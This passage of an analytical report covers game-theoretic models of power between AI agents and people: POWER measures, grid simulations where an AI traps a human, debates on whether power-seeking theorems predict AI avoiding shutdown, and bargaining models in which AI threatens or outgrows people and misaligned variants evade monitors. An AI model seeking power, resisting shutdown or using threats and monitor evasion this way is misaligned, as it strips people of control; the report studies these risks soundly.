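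1. For each type, a player's best action gives it at least as much as the mix of actions it actually plays, because a maximum is never smaller than an average.
2. Averaging over types, each player's POWER is therefore at least its expected reward.
3. The players' rewards add up to c in every outcome, so their expected rewards do too. Their total POWER is therefore at least c.
4. The two totals are equal only if every player already does as well as it could, given what the others do. That is the definition of an equilibrium.

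In matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so the payoffs sum to 0 (c = 0). If both players always show heads, the player who wants a match gets 1 and can't do better. The other gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, although they can't both win. At the equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, and neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does.

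| How often both players show heads | POWER of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
| 75 per cent of the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |

Total POWER exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Stavrianos described this as double counting, because a player that makes a mistake still has the POWER to correct it, and its opponent has the POWER to exploit it.

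He suggested that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The theorem supports this only for the end point of that process, because a single improvement can raise the total. If the player who wants a match shows heads half the time and the other shows heads 75 per cent of the time, total POWER is 0.5. If the first player then improves its strategy by always showing heads, the second can win every round by switching to tails, so total POWER rises to 1.5.

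A commenter on the post found it odd that the players' total POWER is highest when they all play badly, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the shares would have a constant sum by definition, which would hide the fact that bad play creates opportunities for others.

Stavrianos also suspected that players with identical rewards would each have the maximum possible POWER. This is true if they coordinate well, but in the earlier common-interest game, where two agents get 10 each from the first option and 1 each from the second, both have a POWER of only 1 if they are stuck on the second. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposed a more general relationship between alignment and POWER scarcity, which was the reason for wanting an alignment score.

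Unlike the cosine between utility vectors, POWER depends on who controls which outcome. At equilibrium, the players' POWER adds up to 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 6 in the rearranged version, which has the same payoff pairs in different cells. These totals are the sums of the players' equilibrium payoffs, because a player's POWER at any equilibrium equals its expected reward. So when each player has a single known goal, POWER adds no information at equilibrium beyond the payoffs.

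### Two agents on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and an earlier post in the same series measure POWER in simulations with a "human" agent and an "AI" agent. The agents learn in a fixed order, which avoids the problem of multiple equilibria. The human learns first, while the AI moves at random as if it were part of nature. The human's behaviour then stays fixed while the AI trains against it. The simulations repeat this for many pairs of reward functions to calculate how much reward each agent can expect from each state. The order represents a world in which AI learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

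The human's POWER in this setup is therefore the value of habits that the human learned before the AI arrived. Under Stavrianos and Turner's definition, it would be the best the human could do against the AI.

The first grid was three squares by three. Each agent could stand on any of the nine squares, including the one the other was on, so there were 81 joint states. Each joint state had its own reward, so an agent's reward could depend on the other's position as well as its own.

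When the agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER. In this case, the human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER was 0.921 when it stood in a corner and the AI stood in the centre, where more moves are available, and 0.914 when they swapped places.

When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5. The human was now best off in the centre with the AI in a corner. The AI also preferred the centre, but the human's position barely affected it. Harris and Suo called this *instrumental misalignment by default*, because positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other even though their goals weren't opposed.

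They then varied the correlation between the goals and found that it had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation in POWER rose to zero. This threshold depends on how they modelled partly correlated goals. A goal correlation of 0.2 meant a 20 per cent chance that the agents had identical goals and an 80 per cent chance that their goals were unrelated. Each state's POWER is a weighted average of its values in those two cases, so it changes linearly by construction. The results might differ for two agents whose goals are always slightly similar.

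Harris and Suo then moved to a maze with 31 open squares and 961 joint states, keeping the goals unrelated. They also tested a rule that the agents could not occupy the same square, so that one could block the other. The correlation in POWER changed as follows:

| Agents | Can share a square | Cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

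Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so preferred to keep apart. But it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Below that, the AI gave too little weight to the future for trapping the human to be worth much.

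The human plans as if the AI moved at random. This probably explains some of the opposition, because an AI with more options can depart further from that assumption. A human that learned alongside the AI might adapt, and the experiments can't show how much of the opposition would remain. The AI, by contrast, knows the human's behaviour perfectly. A reader asked whether two agents with identical goals might still compete for resources if neither could be sure of the other's intentions, and Harris replied that the model offered little insight into this.

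Harris and Suo also warned against using correlation to measure alignment in the real world. Suppose a human and an AI agree on the values of 99 outcomes, which range from 1 to 99, but the human assigns 0 to one more outcome and the AI assigns it 100. The correlation between their values is 0.94, yet an AI that can choose freely will pick the human's worst outcome.

### Unrelated goals in the vector model

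In the vector model, an agent may fight to take over the share of another agent with unrelated goals (k = 0), but it is indifferent to how the other agent uses its power. On the grid, the human did worse when an AI with unrelated goals had more freedom to act.

Agents with unrelated goals can also come into conflict because they need the same resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled this in 2015 with a universe of separate regions, where an agent cares about only some regions. If it can take resources from a region it doesn't care about and use them to gain something elsewhere, every optimal plan does so. The agent then harms anyone living in that region without being hostile to them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad replied that the weight the agent gives each region is an input to the model. If designers set a high enough weight for the region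 where people live, the same theorems imply that the agent will bring resources into it.

Power also doesn't have to be scarce. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another friend suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so all of them have absolute power at once. They lose it when they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other. Stavrianos and Turner's definition gives the same result, because it measures what a player can get given how the others actually behave.

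### Do the theorems predict that AI will seek power?

Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. In his view, Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show this, for three reasons.

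The theorems about POWER-seeking are mainly about avoiding shutdown. If an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would try in the first place. An agent can also seek POWER to benefit people or save whales.

Thorstad's second objection uses an imaginary Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight places to stay and the rest of the world has two, the best of the ten is in Dreamland in 80 per cent of the possible reward assignments. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there, and designers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland. One could avoid this conclusion by not counting Dreamland's states separately, on the grounds that a sensible agent would see them as much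 the same, but then one can't infer much from the fact that shutdown counts as only one state. POWER depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as the cosine depends on which outcomes the modeller includes.

His third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make that person likely to commit one. The number of such rearrangements would matter only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values, and the theorems don't model training.

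This third objection seems right, and it limits what the theorems can establish alone. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good enough values is weaker. He prompted the language model GPT-4o to answer as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it replied that it would not infect people with tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model can produce the right answer, but a system's statements about an imagined case are poor evidence of how it will act with a real task and real tools.

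Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had offered a partial answer in 2022. They conjectured that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most of these goals would favour seeking power. Thorstad objected that the conjecture goes well beyond what they had proved.

Turner later rejected part of the framing. The copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website now opens with a warning against the misconception that reward functions specify goals. Turner argues that reward in training mostly determines how strongly each experience changes the system, and that the system need not end up with reward as its goal. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function therefore doesn't directly describe what a trained system will do. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to the goals a system uses internally to plan. The constant-sum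 theorem still applies, because its proof works for any utilities the players might have.

Tarsney replied to Thorstad's 2024 paper with a more general argument that doesn't rely on reinforcement learning. He imagines an agent whose goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. If one option lets the agent bring about everything a second option does and more, it is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends what it can do in every direction, it is practically certain to choose that option. Staying alive usually counts as such an option, because a living agent can generally do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died.

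However, many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it an acceptable outcome for certain instead of 92 per cent of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome instead of 11 per cent. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

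Near-absolute power is an exception, because almost any agent would prefer it to almost anything else, unless getting it has serious downsides or the alternative is very good. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is more predictive for an AI that could take over the world than for one that has to live among many strong rivals. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, so he doesn't answer Thorstad's third objection.

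### Measuring the power of people affected by AI

More recent work has measured how an AI's actions affect the power of the people around it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps one user in a space shared with a bystander. It measures *empowerment*, the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. A person has two bits of empowerment if four equally likely actions lead to four different states, but none if the assistant makes all four lead to the same state.

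The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time than it would if the assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues proved that this happens when the assistant chooses actions that help the user but hurt the bystander often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains elsewhere.

They tested this on 400 random grid layouts with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each set of assistant abilities. One version of the assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander's own empowerment. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander:

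| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More ability didn't always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The goal-inferring assistant probably froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere. These results support Harris and Suo's finding that indifference can be harmful, but they show that the harm depends heavily on the assistant's objective.

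An assistant could instead maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the others, but the user achieved fewer goals. The user and bystander followed fixed strategies, so neither could learn to work around the assistant.

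Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making human power the AI's goal. They developed a measure closer to POWER than to empowerment, related to those in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

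I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

so someone who can choose between four goals and be sure of reaching any of them has two bits. Squaring rewards reliability. Two goals that a person can reach for certain add 2 to the sum, while four goals that the person would reach half the time add only 1.

The measure for a whole group gives extra weight to those with least power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with two bits each have a P of 1. If one has four bits and the other has one, P falls to 0.83, although they have more bits in total. In fact, once one of them is down to one bit, no gain for the other can bring P back to 1. Smaller losses can be offset, but at a high price: if one person falls from two bits to 1.5, the other has to rise from two to about 2.8. An AI that simply added up people's bits could make up for any loss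 to one person with an equal gain for another.

Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a model of how people would behave under each possible goal, including how they respond to what the AI has done so far, but it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. The model takes people's behaviour as given rather than assuming that they play a best response to the AI's policy, which they can't observe. Like Harris and Suo's fixed learning order, this avoids having to choose an equilibrium. If the model predicts people's behaviour wrongly, the AI will misjudge how much power they have.

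## How the threat of conflict sets a settlement

Under the fight-or-not rule, the weather agent could keep its 30 per cent of the cluster or fight for more, but it could not ask for more. Bargaining theory lets the agents make each other offers. In the models below, both agents know what each would get from a fight, and this knowledge shapes their deal even if they never fight.

Suppose the cluster is worth 1 to whichever agent controls it. A fight would destroy a fifth of that value, and the laboratory's agent would have a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest. That agent can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and the weather agent can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These expected payoffs add up to 0.8, so a peaceful deal saves 0.2 for the agents to share.

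### Nash's product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what each side should expect from such a situation. He assumed two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. They can choose any deal from a given set, including lotteries between deals, and if they fail to agree they get the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

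- It never picks a deal if another one is better for both sides.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they get the same.
- Rescaling one side's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- Removing deals that the rule would not have picked doesn't change the one it picks.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement,

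(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

To see why, we can choose units in which disagreement is worth 0 to each side and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can then add imaginary deals until the set is a symmetric square with one side along the line where the total is 2. The first two conditions pick (1, 1) from the square. Removing the imaginary deals can't change that choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

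On the cluster, the rule gives each agent its conflict payoff plus half of the 0.2 that peace saves, which comes to 0.66 for the laboratory's agent and 0.34 for the weather agent. When two agents divide a prize of 1 and value every part of it equally, agent 1 gets

(1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

If the weather agent found a spare machine that raised its conflict payoff from 0.24 to 0.34, its settlement would rise to 0.39, even though it would never use the machine.

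In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack own nine goods and barter without money. Under the rule, Bill swaps a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball more than Jack does but gives it up because he has little else to offer for the things he wants most. If the two could pay each other and the figures were dollar values, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

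An agent's attitude to risk also affects its share. If both agents get nothing without a deal, and the weather agent's utility is the square root of its share, which makes it risk-averse, Nash's rule gives it only a third of the prize. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from different axioms. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the risk-averse agent would get 38 per cent. The two rules agree in the original cluster example.

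Dropping the condition of equal treatment leads to the weighted version, which maximises

(u₁ − d₁)ʷ(u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ʷ,

where w is agent 1's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. The laboratory's agent then gets 0.56 + 0.2w. With w = 0.75 it gets 0.71, and even with all the bargaining power it gets only 0.76. The weight divides up what peace saves, and the disagreement point determines everything else.

### Patience as power

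Nash's conditions don't describe how the parties reach the deal or where w comes from. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys his model and its many variations.

Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a prize of 1. The other agent either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one period later. Each period of delay multiplies what agent i gets by its discount factor δᵢ, which is below 1. To rule out empty threats, Rubinstein required each agent's strategy to be a best response after every history of offers, a condition called *subgame perfection*.

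Let x be what agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y what agent 2 keeps when it proposes. A proposer offers exactly enough to make the other side willing to accept now rather than wait for its own turn:

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Solving these gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With discount factors of 0.95 for agent 1 and 0.90 for agent 2, agent 1 gets 0.10/0.145, or about 0.69, of the prize if it makes the first offer. If agent 2 makes the first offer, agent 1 gets about 0.66. Most of agent 1's advantage therefore comes from its patience rather than the order of play. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the order stops mattering and agent 1 gets 0.67. This split is the weighted Nash solution when disagreement is worth 0 to both agents and each agent's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate. Two equally patient agents split the prize evenly in this limit.

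The agents settle at once, so an observer would never see the patient one wait. However, the prediction is fragile:

- If each round costs a fixed amount instead, a first proposer with even slightly lower costs takes the whole prize. With slightly higher costs, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost per round.
- If the agents can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium.
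- With three agents taking turns, every division is an equilibrium once the common discount factor is at least one half.

Binmore and colleagues thought the problem with cents would seldom matter in practice. It may matter more for software agents, which can exchange offers in milliseconds and lose almost nothing by waiting for another round.

People also depart from the model in experiments. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. The players tended to refuse unequal offers.

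### What happens when talks fail

A modeller who uses Nash's formula has to decide what counts as disagreement. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between an agent that walks out, an outside event that breaks off the talks, and talks that go on forever. These three cases lead to different settlements.

If each refused offer carries a small chance of an accidental fight on the cluster, and delay doesn't otherwise reduce the agents' payoffs, the conflict payoffs are the disagreement point. The laboratory's agent then gets close to 0.66 and the weather agent close to 0.34. The settlement is different if a fight starts only when an agent chooses it, and the agents are equally patient and bargain quickly. Each would get half if neither could fight. The weather agent would get only 0.24 by fighting, so its option to fight doesn't affect the settlement. The laboratory's agent can get 0.56 by fighting,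 so the weather agent has to offer it exactly that much. This leaves the weather agent with 0.44, compared with 0.34 when fights start by accident.

Even a small change in when an agent can leave can affect the second result. The result holds if an agent can leave only after refusing an offer, so that the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If an agent can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as when hanging up a telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes the threat to leave.

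Agents may also keep affecting each other while they negotiate. Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) has the two sides play a fixed game in every period that passes without a deal, much as the cluster agents might keep sending padded requests. If the players are patient enough, this model can have many equilibria, some with long delays even though everyone is rational and fully informed. Esteban and Sákovics made the disagreement point depend on the set of possible outcomes, because agents fight differently over different sets.

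### Why some deal beats fighting

The political scientist James Fearon applied the same reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so the two sides could in principle agree to its expected result and avoid the destruction. Many scholars had said that states fight when each expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon argued that this doesn't explain why they fail to find a settlement that both prefer.

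Let q be the probability that state A would win, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to each side, as fractions of the value of the prize. War is worth q − c_A to A and 1 − q − c_B to B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

q − c_A and q + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, and its width is the total cost of war. In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each of them between $30 and $70. On the cluster, q is 0.7 and the expected costs are 0.14 and 0.06, so the range runs from 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56 to 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76. Nash's solution is the midpoint, 0.66.

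The result requires three assumptions. First, there is a true probability of victory, and both sides know it exists even if their estimates differ. Second, neither side enjoys gambling over the stakes. A dislike of gambling widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and can create one even if fighting destroys nothing. Third, the sides can divide the prize finely enough to reach a settlement in that range.

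Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a weaker explanation for war in practice than in principle. Two princes couldn't share the Spanish throne, and a dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states have often paid for what they couldn't divide, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have allocated building contracts by lottery. He concluded that when leaders can't divide a prize, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

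### How alignment widens the range

The fight-or-not rule has the gap Fearon identified, because it compares conflict with the current division of power instead of with the best available deal. *Alignment, conflict, powerseeking* doesn't discuss deals either. The following result is new to this report and combines Fearon's range with the vector model.

As before, total power is 1, k is the cosine between the agents' preferences, and conflict destroys a fraction c of all power and leaves agent 1 with an expected share q of the rest. Suppose the agents can transfer power, and a settlement gives agent 1 a share x.

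1. The settlement is worth x + (1 − x)k to agent 1 and (1 − x) + xk to agent 2. These add up to 1 + k whatever x is.
2. Conflict reduces the total to (1 − c)(1 + k), so peace saves c(1 + k).
3. Transferring a unit of power raises the recipient's payoff by 1 − k and not by 1, because the recipient was already getting k from that unit in the other agent's hands. The giver loses the same amount.
4. The transfer that moves the whole saving from one agent to the other is therefore c(1 + k)/(1 − k) units of power. This is the width of the bargaining range.

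The range runs from (1 − c)q − ck/(1 − k) to (1 − c)q + c/(1 − k), cut off at 0 and 1 because no agent can hold less than none of the power or more than all of it. With c = 0.2 and even odds, it changes with k as follows:

| Cosine (k) | Shares for agent 1 at which neither agent prefers conflict | Width |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 only | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
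| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Under the simple rule, the weather agent fights at k = 0 because it holds 0.3 of the cluster and expects 0.4 from conflict. But any share between 0.4 and 0.6 for the weather agent would leave both agents better off than conflict, so the laboratory's agent should hand over at least a tenth of the cluster. At the rule's threshold of k = 1/3, this range becomes wide enough to include the weather agent's current share. Below the threshold, the current division can't last, but the agents can agree on a new one instead of fighting.

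The same is true of the agent that preferred to see resources destroyed. If the weather agent holds 0.3 of the cluster, expects to keep the same share after a fight, and has a cosine of −0.5 with the laboratory's agent, it fights under the rule. The range of settlements runs from about 0.307 to 0.373, so transferring less than one per cent of the cluster to the weather agent would prevent the fight.

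When two agents' preferences are exactly opposite, the range of divisions both would accept shrinks to a single point, where both are indifferent between settling and fighting. In this example, if the cosine between their preferences is 2/3 or more, each agent would accept any division, even one that gives it no power.

k changes the width of the range but not its midpoint, which is (1 − c)q + c/2. The midpoint is also the Nash solution whenever k is between −1 and 1. In the example where the laboratory's agent wins 70 per cent of the time, it gets 0.66 of the power whether the agents' preferences are unrelated or fairly similar. Better alignment gives the agents more acceptable deals and makes the choice among them matter less, but equal bargainers still divide power according to how they would do in a fight.

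The result depends on power being divisible and transferable. Computing hours are both, but an agent can't easily hand over its skill or reputation, and control of a single switch can't be split except by a lottery or by taking turns. The result also assumes linear payoffs, meaning that an extra unit of power is worth as much to an agent that has plenty as to one that has little. Both agents must agree on c, q and k, and share the zero point at which nobody has any power. Finally, q has to stay the same after a transfer. This assumption may fail because an agent that gains power today may be more likely to win tomorrow, a problem known as shifting power.

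### When one side no longer needs the other

In these models, either side can end up with less than it had before the bargaining began. If the laboratory's agent had a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight, Nash's solution would give the weather agent 0.18 of the cluster, down from the 0.3 it started with. The deal would be peaceful and efficient, but the weather agent would be worse off than if the other agent had never threatened it.

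*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this point to people and advanced AI. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship between species that benefits both. The paper argues against the hope that mutual need will keep people and AI systems on good terms whatever the AI's goals are.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources and settle by the weighted Nash rule. The AI makes resources more productive in people's hands, so people need only a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI's payoff is

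(1 − α) × its own goal output + α × people's payoff,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about people. Its goal output is its capability κ multiplied by the resources it keeps. This output falls to a fraction θ of that amount if people get too little to sustain the labour and infrastructure that the AI uses, so θ measures the AI's independence from people. If bargaining fails, people lose part of what they had before AI.

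The main result concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other can exist only if

x_h < 1 − θ.

An AI that would keep 80 per cent of its productivity without people will give up at most 20 per cent of the resources for their help. If people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, no division benefits both sides. Whether such a division exists doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because capability multiplies what the AI gains from people's help and what it gives up for that help by the same factor.

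Even if an AI can produce nothing without people, they aren't guaranteed a good deal. Suppose people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining broke down, and they could keep working on very little. An AI with all the bargaining power would then leave them with half of their pre-AI payoff.

Once the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), only its care for people can keep the relationship mutualistic. Whatever the bargaining rule, α must then be at least

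κx_h/(κx_h + b),

where b is people's payoff before AI, 0.63 in Mohseni's calculations. If people need a third of the resources, the minimum is 0.84 for κ = 10 and 0.998 for κ = 1,000. This is the basis for Mohseni's claim that the required alignment approaches perfection as AI becomes more capable.

That claim assumes what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI, relative to its value to people. If the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with capability, the minimum in this example stays at about 0.35. Mohseni tested 16,384 parameter combinations under both assumptions. The required α was 0.9 or more in 42 per cent of them when goals were insatiable, and in none otherwise. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose. α itself also depends on the units of the two payoffs, so an α of 0.998 isn't comparable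 to a cosine of 0.998.

Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave nothing to people will take over unless the expected penalty for doing so is at least the share that aligned variants give away. Suppose aligned variants give away a third, and monitors confiscate half the resources of any misaligned variant they catch. If monitors catch 90 per cent of misaligned variants, the expected penalty is 0.45 and the aligned variants survive, but at 60 per cent the penalty falls to 0.30 and the aligned variants die out. If the monitors come from the same AI population and initially catch 90 per cent, the aligned variants lose once about 26 per cent of the population is misaligned. Developers can also impose penalties by choosing which models to copy and retire, so the result doesn't imply that selection will favour misaligned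 systems.

An AI's dependence on people helps only those it can't replace. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent controls the AI's computing supply and stays better off than before until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else needs the AI to be fairly well aligned long before that point. Most of this gap comes from the assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without that assumption, they wouldn't need any alignment either when the AI is 50 per cent independent.

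The condition x_h < 1 − θ seems sound, since an indifferent AI has no reason to give up more for help than the help is worth. The step from this condition to instability is weaker. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI's independence will grow with its capability and that the losses people can inflict on it will shrink relative to what it can produce. Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people could keep AI dependent on them. Most of the paper's results treat AI as a single party, but the second assumption is less plausible if there are many AI systems, because people could rely on some of them to inflict losses on others, and those losses would also grow with capability.

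The conclusion may also be less bad for people than the word "mutualism" makes it sound. If the AI is fully independent but people can inflict losses equal to 40 per cent of its potential output, a deal can still leave people with the third they need. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would do better without people, but people might be content with it. They also lose nothing if an AI that doesn't need them leaves them alone. Mohseni accepts this but expects an AI with insatiable goals to compete with people for land, energy and materials.

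### Does bargaining reward threats?

Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to make AI worse off while they still have it. In Nash's bargain, this is equally good advice for the AI. If a settlement depends on what each side would get from a fight, both have a reason to prepare for one.

Nash's first paper assumed that neither agent could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped this assumption. Each agent first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, d₁ and d₂. With a prize of 1 to divide, agent 1 gets (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so it wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and agent 2 wants it to be as small as possible. A threat that would lower its maker's payoff by 0.1 is therefore worth making if it would lower the other agent's payoff by more. When the agents can pay each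 other and value money linearly, the result equals the Kalais' coco value, whose competitive part measures this contest of threats.

In theory, the threats themselves cost nothing because nobody has to carry them out. But real agents may have to spend resources on them. Suppose each agent on the cluster can pay 0.02 for a tool that would lower the other's conflict payoff by 0.1. The payoffs after bargaining, with the laboratory's agent first, are:

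| | Weather agent doesn't buy | Weather agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory's agent doesn't buy** | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.61, 0.37 |
| **Laboratory's agent buys** | 0.69, 0.29 | 0.64, 0.32 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by buying the tools, whatever the other does, but if both buy, the two threats cancel out and each agent has wasted 0.02. The tools would also make any fight more destructive.

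The objection is therefore correct about Nash's solution, but the solution describes what rational bargainers would do without recommending it. Binmore and colleagues set aside the question of what a just agreement would be. They also stress that threats count in Nash's model only if they bind the player who makes them. An agent that could back out of a costly threat usually would, so the other side would ignore the threat. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave Nash's solution a firmer foundation and extended it to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may therefore have more reason to take threats seriously.

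The incentive to lower the other agent's conflict payoff also depends on how conflict starts. If it happens only when an agent chooses it, the laboratory's agent gets its own conflict payoff of 0.56 and gains nothing by lowering the weather agent's. The weather agent would still gain by lowering the laboratory agent's payoff, at least until that payoff fell to 0.5.

Agents could also agree on a fixed division before they start to arm. An even split wouldn't work when preferences are unrelated, because the laboratory's agent can get 0.56 by fighting. But they could give 0.6 to the laboratory's agent and 0.4 to the weather agent, and refuse to renegotiate as long as both prefer this to conflict. Neither would then gain by making a fight worse for the other, although the laboratory's agent could still reopen the deal by raising its own conflict payoff above 0.6. Alignment makes such agreements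 easier because it widens the range of divisions that both agents would accept. At k = 0.5, the laboratory's agent would accept any share of power between 0.36 and 0.96, and so would the weather agent, so they could agree on an even split.

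## Why rational agents may still fight

Almost every fight in the previous section had an alternative that both agents would have preferred, which makes it puzzling that rational agents ever fight. Fearon found two explanations convincing. In one, an agent has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. In the other, an agent cannot credibly commit to a deal.

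### Gambling on the other side's weakness

Suppose agents A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would win a fight with probability 0.5. Fighting costs A 0.1. It costs B either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A low-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, and a high-cost B expects 0.1. A can therefore demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or gamble on 0.9, which only a high-cost B will accept. If B fights, A expects 0.4. Let h be the probability that B's cost is high. The gamble is then worth

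0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.5h,

which is more than 0.6 when h is above 0.4. As h passes 0.4, the risk of a fight jumps from zero to almost 60 per cent. It then falls, because B becomes more likely to give in.

A low-cost B would like to tell A that its cost is only 0.1, since A would then offer it 0.4. But a high-cost B would say the same, because it too would rather have 0.4 than 0.1. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and gambles on offering 0.1. A knows the odds and accepts some risk of war in return for a better deal if B gives in, which *Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) stresses is different from making a mistake.

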